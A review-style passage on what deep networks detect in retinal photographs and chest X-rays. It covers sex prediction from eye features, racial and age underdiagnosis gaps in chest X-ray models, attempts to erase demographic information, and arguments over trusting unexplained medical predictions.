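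Men's eyes are longer than women's on average, and a longer eye stretches the retina and thins the choroid. Men's eyes were 0.86 mm longer in the 2020 volunteers, or about 0.6 standard deviations, although both sexes were equally short-sighted. On Kumejima the difference was 0.43 mm, or 0.5 standard deviations. A network that read eye length perfectly and used nothing else would predict sex with an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.67.

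Eye length could account for some of the redness in men, but it cannot explain the vessel angles. The main vessels move closer to the fovea as an eye gets longer, but women have shorter eyes than men and their vessels run closer to the fovea. Dieck and colleagues mention eyeball shape as another explanation. An imaging study found that women's eyeballs are shaped more like a rugby ball than men's, which would bring the upper and lower vessels closer together.

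Ito and colleagues found that women's retinas were thinner than men's in all nine regions of the macula, after adjusting for age, refraction and eye length. The gap was roughly a third to two thirds of a standard deviation, larger than any of the five differences from Vancouver. Consistent with this, Menten and colleagues' generator produced thicker maculas when it turned female eyes into male ones. But a flat photograph shows thickness only indirectly, if at all, so this difference may help networks that use OCT scans more than those that use photographs.

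### How much of the prediction the measurements explain

A feature with a d of 0.25, typical of the five that Delavari and colleagues confirmed, predicts sex with an AUC of only 0.57. To see what several such features could do together, score each one so that men have the higher average. Let k be the number of features and ρ the correlation between any two of them within each sex. The best linear formula then separates the sexes by a distance D, where

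D² = k·d² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the features are independent, ρ is zero and the squared distances add. Five features then give a D² of 0.31 and an AUC of 0.65. Google's AUC of 0.97 requires a D² of about 7.1, which would take 113 independent features of this size.

Even a slight correlation between the features makes that impossible. As k grows, D² approaches a limit of d²/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 0.625, so the AUC cannot exceed 0.71 however many features one adds. For such features to reach an AUC of 0.97, the correlation would have to be below 0.01. Real features would not all be equally correlated, and some could offset one another, but many differences this weak seem unlikely to produce the whole result.

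The Japanese measurements separate the sexes better because the colour differences are larger. The AUC of 0.804 on Kumejima corresponds to a squared distance (D²) of about 1.5, which is a fifth of the D² for Google's network and a little over a third of that for Roa and colleagues' networks in Germany. These shares are only rough because the populations differ.

Colour cannot explain the rest of the gap. Dieck and colleagues' network reached the equivalent of an AUC of about 0.91 on photographs from which they had subtracted the local average colour. Its predictions also overlapped little with those made from the unprocessed photographs, which suggests that a network can predict sex in more than one way.

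Measurement error may explain part of the shortfall. The observed d equals the true d multiplied by √r, where r is the measurement's reliability, the share of its variation that is not error. If half the variation came from errors in tracing the vessels, a true difference of 0.35 would appear as 0.25. Then 58 independent features would be enough, instead of 113.

Researchers have also left many features of the retina unmeasured. The Japanese formula uses average colours in a few circles and ignores texture, the width of the vessels and most of the retina beyond the disc. Delavari and colleagues had no hypotheses about the shape of the fovea. Yet Korot and colleagues found that foveal disease made sex much harder to predict, and most of the BagNet's evidence for "female" came from the macula. A few strong features in these areas would explain more than dozens of weak ones.

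Traces of how staff took the photographs could also contribute. Men and women might differ in pupil size, in how wide they open their eyes or in make-up, but none of these studies measured those differences. The agreement on colour and vessel angles makes it likely that part of the signal is anatomical, but nobody has explained the other four fifths of the squared distance.

None of these studies directly tested whether a network relies on these measurements to tell the sexes apart. Such a test would take the measurements in the same eyes that a strong network has scored, then compare men and women whose measurements match. If the network still separates them almost as well, it must be using something else.

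### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether doctors could learn to see the differences. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each pair from one man and one woman, and asked which was the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of such images were right 52.0% of the time. Neither group did better than guessing.

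Everyone then received about 15 minutes of training. They saw a short presentation on the new features and practised on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown after each. On a second block of 100 pairs, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

The share of correct answers on random pairs is an AUC, so people's AUC rose from about 0.52 to 0.66. That is close to the 0.65 that five independent features of this size would allow, and not far below the network's 0.73.

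An earlier attempt was much less successful. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online that taught people to judge the angle between two veins on the nasal side of the disc. After 50 practice images with feedback, 210 people averaged 54% correct on 50 test images, and ophthalmologists did no better than the rest. Combining everyone's answers raised accuracy to 58%, and the best individuals reached about 70%.

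The two scores can't be compared directly, because choosing between two pictures is easier than judging one. Under the normal model, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single images. Even after this conversion, Delavari and colleagues' participants did better than those who took the quiz.

It is less clear that the named features caused the improvement. The study had no group that practised with feedback but without the presentation, and people can learn a visual distinction from examples alone. The quiz is some evidence against practice alone as the explanation, because its users also had 50 practice images with feedback and gained little, but they were a different group looking at different photographs. Scores in the Vancouver study were also higher during practice (74% for ophthalmologists and 80% for the others) than afterwards, so some of the gain made with feedback was lost by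 the next block.

### From sex differences to disease

In their 2025 study of diabetic retinopathy, Delavari and colleagues selected 2,967 retinal photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Their heatmaps mostly highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and large vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow.

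The heatmaps are weak evidence that diabetic disease differs between the sexes. Each one shows which parts of an image supported the network's answer, and the researchers looked only at correct answers. A study that was not about diabetic disease had already found the same division between disc and macula with the BagNet, so the maps could differ by sex even if the disease does not. Because the researchers matched the sexes by severity, their data also cannot show which sex develops proliferative disease more often.

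They also argue that diabetic eyes may contain extra signs of sex, because an AUC of 0.75 is high for a network trained on 2,071 images. But that network had first learned to predict sex from healthy eyes. The network trained without this step reached 0.72, no better than their earlier network for healthy eyes.

The Japanese team used its formula to calculate a fundus sex index, the probability that an eye belongs to a woman. On Kumejima, the index averaged 0.35 in men and 0.64 in women. The team treated it as a measure of how masculine or feminine a retina is, and examined whether it varied with other traits among people of the same sex.

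Taller people had more masculine retinas overall, with a correlation of −0.40 between height and the index, but only because men are taller. The correlation was 0.01 among men and −0.04 among women. Smoking followed the same pattern. Eye length had a correlation of about −0.12 with the index within each sex, so it accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation.

*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) reports one exception. Women with high blood pressure had a more feminine index than women without it (0.68 versus 0.63), as did women with diabetes (0.74 versus 0.64). The team had expected the opposite, since female hormones are thought to protect against both diseases. When they split the women at age 50, they found the association only in the older group. They proposed that high hormone levels might delay these diseases until after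 menopause.

Only 27 women had diabetes, and the team did not measure hormones. When they put sex, age, smoking and both diseases into one model, only sex had a significant association with the index. Older women are more likely to have high blood pressure, so age may have produced the original result. The team still suggests using the index in behavioural science, for example to test whether men who become nurses have more feminine retinas. But the formula has an AUC of 0.80, so an index of 0.6 in a man may only be a classification error.

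## Whether disease-detecting models use the demographic information they encode

Predicting sex from a retinal image does not affect anyone's treatment, but a network that detects disease could do harm if its output depended on the patient's sex or race as well as on the disease. Gichoya and colleagues found that X-rays reveal race, which suggested a reason why disease-detecting networks wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than others. Showing that these networks use demographic information has proved much harder than showing that they encode it.

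### Missed disease by race, sex, age and insurance

The worry dates from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and a pool of all three with 707,626 images. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients' images that a network labels "no finding", and used the same threshold for everyone. If a hospital used such a network to sort its queue, ill patients labeled "no finding" would wait longer to see a doctor.

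Only the MIMIC-CXR data included race and insurance. In these data, the networks missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and people with Medicaid. The rate of missed disease was often higher still in patients who belonged to two of these groups, and it was higher in Hispanic women than in White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert. In the NIH collection, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the estimate for people over 80 came from only 37 images, and the NIH admits patients whose illnesses it is studying.

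The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were selectively underdiagnosing these patients, since a network that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't identify the cause, because anything that raises a group's "no finding" scores in both ill and healthy people produces the same pattern.

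### From predicting race to diagnosing by race

A network's ability to predict race from a medical image shows only that the image contains information about race. For a disease-detecting network to use that information in a diagnosis, its features must retain it and its prediction layer must give it some weight.

Let h be the list of features that a disease network computes from an image, and w the weights of its prediction layer, so that the score is w·h. Suppose that, among people with the same disease status, the average features of two racial groups differ by δ. Their average scores then differ by

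w·δ.

In this simple picture, race is easy to recover from the features if δ is large, but the model's use of that information depends on w·δ. This product can be zero even when δ is large, because positive and negative contributions may cancel or the weights may be zero wherever the groups differ.

The usual probe trains a new prediction layer on a frozen disease network, and it measures only whether the network encodes demographic information. Gichoya and colleagues got positive results with it and warned that disease models risk relying on race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues disputed that inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), the journal version of their 2021 preprint. They tested how much a probe reveals by applying it to four networks on CheXpert images. The table gives the AUC for race.

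| What the frozen network had learned | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, yet a new layer could predict race from its features as well as from those of the disease networks. Evidently, learning to detect disease had not taught the disease networks to extract race. Most image features preserve enough of the picture to make this prediction possible.

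Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probes', and it detected disease about as well as an ordinary disease network. An ordinary disease network therefore discards much of the information about race that it could keep, and keeping it has no clear benefit. The researchers found no strong evidence that their disease networks used race, but some statistical tests indicated small differences in the outputs, so the networks may have used it weakly.

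### Balanced test sets

Researchers usually split a hospital's images at random, so the test set has the same imbalances as the training set. In both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are younger on average than White patients and more often have images labelled "no finding". Glocker and colleagues kept the same trained network but resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The table gives the underdiagnosis rate.

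| Test images | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The original MIMIC-CXR gap looks like a shift in scores. The network wrongly called 25% of ill Black patients' images healthy, compared with 19% for ill White patients. It correctly recognised 80% of healthy images from Black patients and 75% of those from White patients. Under the normal model, both differences correspond to "healthy" scores about 0.2 standard deviations higher for Black patients. The AUC was 0.85 in both groups.

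Differences in which diseases Black and White patients have could cause part of this shift, even if the networks make no use of race. Among MIMIC-CXR images not labelled "no finding", pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) appears in 38% of those from White patients and 27% of those from Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that patients whose disease the networks missed were less likely than other ill patients to have effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion. If a network missed 5% of ill patients' images with effusion and 28% of those without, it would miss 19% of ill White patients' images and 22% of ill Black patients' images, a difference about half the size of the observed gap.

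The gap hardly changed when the researchers tested the CheXpert-trained network on MIMIC-CXR and vice versa. They took this as a sign that the gap came from the test patients. But Black patients have more "no finding" labels in both collections, so both networks could have learned the same association between race and health.

Some differences between Black and White patients remained after resampling. In CheXpert, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients, and its AUC was slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87). In MIMIC-CXR, it detected 80% of effusions in Black patients and 85% in White patients, but it raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, and its AUC for them was no worse (0.90 against 0.89). Only the CheXpert result suggests that the network was worse at telling ill Black patients from healthy ones.

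Resampling helps to explain the gap, but among the patients the Boston hospital actually had, the network still missed disease more often in those who were Black.

A foundation model, trained on a very large collection of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks, gave more worrying results. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined one whose training data included more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The study compared racial groups and sexes along the three main directions in which the model's features varied, and found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons, versus four for an ordinary disease network. Disease models built on the foundation model also had larger performance gaps between groups. For effusion, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate was about 11% lower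 in Black patients than the average across groups. However, these models were less accurate overall than the ordinary network and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show that stronger encoding caused the larger gaps.

### Encoding and error gaps across thousands of networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested that link on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, with different training methods and settings. They used probes to measure how strongly each network encoded a trait, and compared this with the gap in missed disease between groups. Their approach resembles the one in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, which treats a correlation between encoding and unfairness as the sign of a shortcut.

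Networks that encoded a trait more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. The mix of patients was the same for every network, so it cannot by itself explain why the gaps varied. A setting such as the length of training could have increased both encoding and the gaps. Still, the correlations are hard to explain if no network used demographic information. They do not contradict the probe results of Glocker and colleagues, who compared a few typical networks and did not examine whether gaps grow with encoding.

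The team then tried to correct the networks. One method trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the disease network's features, and penalises the disease network when the prediction is right. In ordinary networks, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrected networks closed this gap while keeping about the same AUC.

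The corrections did not reliably work at other hospitals. The researchers tested the networks on five outside collections, for 16 combinations of disease and trait. For effusion and age, networks with smaller gaps in MIMIC-CXR also tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, networks that were fairer in MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere (correlation −0.50). Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were weak.

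Networks whose features encoded the least about a trait had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gaps in Boston. The published p-values, as low as 10⁻⁹⁴, greatly overstate the certainty of this comparison. The test cannot produce a value that small from the 42 settings compared, so it must have counted bootstrap resamples as data. CheXpert was the only outside collection that recorded race, so the evidence on whether racial fairness transfers comes from one other hospital.

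### Ranking and thresholds

If a network adds the same amount to every score in one group, the order of the scores within that group stays the same, so the group's AUC doesn't change. Its error rates at a shared threshold do change. A different threshold might therefore be enough to correct a shift in scores, but correcting a difference in AUC between groups requires a better network.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested which of these is typical. They took nine public networks that turn images into features and trained a simple prediction layer on each network for each of 13 chest findings, which gave 117 models. In MIMIC-CXR, no model had a significant racial difference in AUC, but 107 had one in their false alarm rate. The median gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. In CheXpert, again no model had a significant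 difference in AUC, but 54 had one in false alarms, with a median gap of 6 per 100. The team also tested another 299 models, most of them built on networks it had trained itself. None had a significant racial difference in AUC in either dataset, but 259 had one in false alarms in MIMIC-CXR and 140 in CheXpert.

When the researchers pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. Since none did within either hospital, the racial difference probably reflected a difference between hospitals, much like the inflated pneumonia scores that Zech and colleagues found.

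For patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the error rates closely fit a shift in scores between Hispanic and White patients. The median model raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' images without the finding and 28% of White patients'. It detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. If scores are normally distributed, both gaps correspond to a shift of about half a standard deviation.

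The gap in false alarms does not seem to come from what the networks had learned about race. The median gap was 9.2 per 100 for the public networks, 9.6 for networks trained on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and 9.3 for one with random weights. But the probes showed that even random features preserve some information about race, which a prediction layer trained on them could still use.

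"No significant difference" also does not rule out real differences in AUC. In MIMIC-CXR the median difference in AUC by race was 0.060, and a difference typically had to reach about 0.082 to be significant. For age, however, AUC differed significantly within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models.

Which group a shared threshold harms depends on the measure. Let p be the share of a group's patients who are healthy, f the underdiagnosis rate and t the share of healthy patients whom the network correctly calls healthy. Among patients with a "no finding" result, the share who are in fact ill is

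f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp].

For Glocker and colleagues' original MIMIC-CXR test results, this gives 39% for White patients and 36% for Black patients. Ill Black patients were more likely than ill White patients to get a false all-clear, but an all-clear was slightly more reliable for Black patients because a larger share of them were healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed the same reversal for women and younger people. Yang and colleagues found a related conflict, in which networks with smaller error gaps between groups for "no finding" had larger gaps in the accuracy of their probabilities.

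Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold before retraining a model. Lotter had already narrowed the racial gap by using a separate threshold for each view. Separate thresholds for each racial group are more problematic. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that racial categories have unclear boundaries, that small groups give unreliable estimates and that the number of thresholds multiplies with every trait. Four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance would require 96 thresholds.

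### Attempts to remove the information

If demographic information causes the gaps, removing it should reduce them. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* tried to remove it by cropping the images to the lungs and by masking out everything beyond a margin around the lungs. The table gives the results on CheXpert for networks trained on MIMIC-CXR.

| Images | AUC for race (probe) | AUC for disease | Racial difference in disease AUC |
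|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Cropping slightly reduced the racial difference with almost no harm to diagnosis. Masking removed more information about race but made diagnosis worse and did not change the racial difference. On MIMIC-CXR itself, cropping neither weakened the encoding nor reduced the difference. With these methods, weakening the encoding did not reliably make results fairer.

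Wang and colleagues distorted the images, hoping to stop disease networks from using demographic shortcuts. The distortion made race much harder to predict but had a modest effect on the disease networks, as the table of gaps in error rate between groups shows.

| Images distorted | Race | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 points | 20.8 points | 2.7 points |
| In training | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.1 |
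| In testing | 4.7 | 18.1 | 2.3 |
| In both | 5.2 | 16.3 | 1.5 |

The abstract reports reductions of 5%, 14% and 22% from distorting the training images, but the reduction for race is only 0.3 percentage points. The confidence intervals are far wider than any of these changes, and the age gap in AUC grew slightly, from 0.114 to 0.125. Distorting only the test images and averaging the network's outputs has a practical advantage, because a hospital could do it without retraining the network or recording anyone's race.

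A more direct approach is to alter the model's features instead of the image. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) mainly tested whether demographic encoding makes it easier to discover whose images a model was trained on, and found that it does not. They also used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the features of two foundation models. LEACE changes the features so that their average is the same in every group, which prevents a linear classifier from using them to predict the group. They then trained small networks to detect disease from the altered features of CheXpert images.

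With features from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and their captions, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 points higher than for the largest age group before erasure and 5.4 points higher after it. With features from RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays, this gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The AUC for disease fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

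Erasure was incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's altered features with an AUC of 0.994. A nonlinear probe also recovered age better from RAD-DINO (0.69) than from BiomedCLIP (0.56), which may explain why the age gap shrank less.

This is the most direct evidence that disease models use age, because a change in the demographic information changed their errors. It does not follow that erasure makes them fair. With a linear prediction layer, the average score would become the same in every group, say c. If p is again the share of a group that is healthy, and healthy people score D higher for "no finding" than ill people on average, then the average score of the ill is

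c − pD.

The network will therefore give ill people lower "no finding" scores and miss fewer of them in groups with many healthy people, such as the young, and miss more in groups with few. This holds only roughly for Askari and Golnari's networks, which were not linear, but with BiomedCLIP the miss rate for the over-80s did rise from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it. Healthy young people probably also received more false alarms, but Askari and Golnari did not analyse these.

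### Why age differs from race

Age is easy to read from an X-ray and is also a useful clue to disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, separated these two properties for 24 patient characteristics in MIMIC-CXR. For each characteristic, they removed the information about it that a linear formula could extract from a model's features, retrained the prediction layer and measured how much the AUC for ten chest findings fell.

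Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, with an AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001. Race had an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read (0.77), but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.018, and removing age lowered it by 0.012. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in these losses, and how strongly the model encoded it explained almost none of the rest. Removing race barely changed the racial gap in AUC, from 0.071 to 0.070.

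These results show that race contributes little to a model's overall accuracy, but they do not rule out a harmful shift in scores. Given the rates of "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, a race-related shift of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to produce the underdiagnosis gap in that dataset, would change an overall AUC of 0.85 by only about 0.001, so a loss of 0.0015 is compatible with a shift of that size. To settle the matter, Kim and colleagues would have needed to compare how often the model missed disease at a fixed threshold before and after removing race. Askari and Golnari made that comparison, but their result for race was inconclusive.

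The evidence that disease models use age is therefore strong. For race, the main finding is that error rates shift between groups when the same threshold is applied to all of them. In the "no finding" results, differences in age and disease between the groups account for much of this shift. It is still unclear whether the models' use of race adds to it.

### Errors in the labels

All these comparisons treat the labels as correct. Software extracted the labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether the software works equally well for every group. The radiologists may also have missed disease more often in some groups, and a network trained on their reports would learn the same error.

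Suppose that radiologists miss 10 of 100 ill patients in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A network misses the same patients, plus a fifth of the remaining ill patients in each group. Measured against the radiologists' labels, its underdiagnosis rate is 20% in both groups, so it looks fair, but it misses 28 ill patients in the first group and 36 in the second.

Resampling, new thresholds and erasure cannot reveal this error, because researchers judge all three by the same labels. Comparing networks with other radiologists helps a little. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a foundation model had larger gaps than board-certified radiologists, which suggests that such models do more than copy human mistakes. To measure the true gaps, researchers would need labels from a source other than the original X-ray reading, such as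 a CT scan or the patient's later diagnosis.

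## What an unexplained prediction justifies in science and in the clinic

Better labels would show how often a disease model is wrong in each group of patients, but not which features of the image produce its answers. A doctor wants to know whether the patient is ill, while a scientist wants to know whether the illness changes the body in a way that shows in the image. A correct diagnosis doesn't answer the scientist's question, because a model can be right for reasons unrelated to the patient's body.

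### Cues that doctors cannot see

Gichoya and colleagues gave the best-known argument for caution in the clinic:

1. Networks learn to recognise race so easily that many diagnostic models can probably do it.
2. A model that relies on this ability may make different errors in different racial groups.
3. Radiologists can't see race in an X-ray and do not usually have it on record when they read one.
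4. A radiologist who checks the model's output therefore cannot tell when race has influenced it.

They conclude that human oversight is of limited use against such errors. The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a model relies on race because it can recognise it. A model can encode race without using it. But the point about oversight applies to any feature that affects the output and that doctors cannot see.

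A radiologist can sometimes catch a model's error without knowing which cue caused it. If the model misses fluid around the lungs, a radiologist who reads the X-ray properly will still find it. This works only if doctors look at the image and can do the task themselves. It fails if a "no finding" label has sent the X-ray to the back of the queue, or if the prediction is one that no doctor can check by eye, such as a heart attack within five years.

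Nor can a radiologist notice a moderate difference in error rates from daily work. The rates of missed disease in Glocker and colleagues' original MIMIC-CXR test were 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 740

ill patients in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. A hospital can collect that many cases from its records without knowing which cue caused the errors. Gichoya and colleagues accordingly recommend audits by race, sex and age, and ask that datasets record race so that researchers can carry them out. Their argument is therefore right about the individual doctor, but a hospital with good labels can still oversee the model.

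Cues that radiologists cannot see can also help patients. In MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*, Ghassemi, one of Gichoya's co-authors, warns that superhuman abilities are harder to control. Obermeyer, who was not on the team, says in the same article that algorithms can also counter bias. His group's algorithm learned from patients' own experience of pain. In knee X-rays, it found sources of pain that disproportionately affect Black patients and that radiologists disproportionately miss. A rule against using any cue that radiologists cannot see would have excluded that algorithm.

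### Reliance without explanation

Doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and trials eventually showed they were wrong.

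These cases support an argument for judging medical AI by its tested accuracy. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient whether or not anyone can explain it. If a trial shows that an unexplained model makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives, a hospital that chooses a simpler but less accurate model accepts avoidable harm. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that doctors would even have a provisional duty to align their verdicts with those of a more accurate system, although its opacity makes this difficult.

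The comparison with drugs has limits. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that the mechanism of aspirin stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) instead compares medical AI to an X-ray machine, which only trained staff may operate because they need to know how it can fail. A network with fixed weights stays the same, as aspirin does, but its accuracy depends on cameras, patients and hospital routines, which change.

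Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the most developed defence of relying on tested accuracy. They first argue that explaining an opaque algorithm does not solve the problem of whether to trust it. Developers usually explain it with another algorithm, such as software that draws a heatmap. The doctor then needs a reason to believe the heatmap, whose workings are just as hard to follow.

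They argue that a person may believe a result if it came from a process that is usually right. They list four signs that a process is reliable: checks against known solutions and real data, tests of whether results survive changes to the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. None of these requires anyone to follow the algorithm's calculations.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor may believe a reliable prediction without being justified in acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first, so accuracy alone cannot determine what they should do.

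An algorithm can also become unreliable without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that rates doubtful scans as serious cancer when the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the risk falls, but the algorithm still rates those scans as serious cancer, so some patients have unnecessary surgery. The hospital cannot easily detect this from its records, because nobody sees what would have happened to those patients without surgery. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could expose the overtreatment.

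In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma answer that their list of signs is open to additions and that trust comes in degrees. This makes their position more flexible but harder to apply. They do not rank the signs or specify how much evidence is enough. A record of past success also gives little reason for trust if nobody has looked for the relevant failures.

### Explanations that reassure

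Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion by criticising the explanations. An explanation of a single prediction is useful only if the doctor can tell a good one from a bad one. With a heatmap, doctors have to supply the missing reason themselves, so they may trust a wrong answer too much. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want models to be judged mainly by validation. They accept, as Cinà and colleagues report, that explanations can help people examine how a model behaves in general.

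Evidence supports both halves of this argument. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, cites an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula. In Ghassemi's own research, experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their decisions just as much.

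Later reviews have mostly repeated the warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping a doctor spot errors. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds the same contradictions in cancer imaging.

Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can use both explanation and validation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. If an explanation shows that a model depends on something absurd, developers can discard the model before a trial begins. Doctors can also check some explanations directly. For example, if a model that uses health records gives weight to a patient's blood sugar, doctors can assess that explanation because they understand the measurement.

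But Cinà and colleagues concede that images are different, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot know whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. For X-rays and retinal photographs, their reply therefore supports giving explanations to developers more than to doctors. The eyeliner that Lang and colleagues found is an example of what developers can learn from explanations. A high AUC would not have revealed it, and a doctor with a patient waiting would probably not have discovered it from one altered photograph.

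### Shortcuts that all hospitals share

If validation is to justify using an unexplained prediction, it has to expose shortcuts. Gichoya and colleagues inferred from their results at other hospitals that the networks did not rely on local differences in how staff take images. That inference is reasonable for differences that really are local, but a simple calculation shows that it does not cover differences that recur across hospitals.

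Suppose three independent clues separate ill patients from healthy ones. Anatomy separates them by 0.5 standard deviations, a practice that all hospitals share by 1.5, and a quirk of the training hospital by 1.0. Squared distances add, so at the training hospital

d² = 0.5² + 1.5² + 1.0² = 3.5,

which gives an AUC of 0.91. At a hospital without the quirk, d² falls to 2.5 and the AUC to 0.87. Every further hospital with the same practice will also give 0.87, whether the researchers test two or twenty. Only when they compare patients whom staff treated in the same way does the AUC drop to 0.64, which is all that the anatomy supports.

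Validation across hospitals can detect a shared shortcut only if the hospitals differ in the practice that creates it. One screening programme that photographs everybody on a schedule may be more informative than ten more university hospitals. Researchers can also break the link between patients' traits and how they are imaged by assigning patients to machines at random, or by imaging the same person in two ways.

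A model that relies on a shared shortcut may still predict accurately, but its predictions can be dangerous to use. A well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. To find such problems, researchers need to test a model on patients whose treatment is still undecided.

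### Understanding through an opaque model

Scientists want to know why a prediction works. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Many philosophers have instead considered the model's opacity the main obstacle.

The argument begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, whether someone moves the coins by hand or a computer does it with code that nobody has read. Schelling lacked evidence that real people move house for such reasons, and the model helped to explain real cities only after researchers found some. The missing evidence, rather than any hidden detail of the code, had prevented understanding.

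Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
- Another predicts future illnesses from medical records. It partly tracks earlier doctors' decisions to order tests, so its link to the causes of disease is uncertain.
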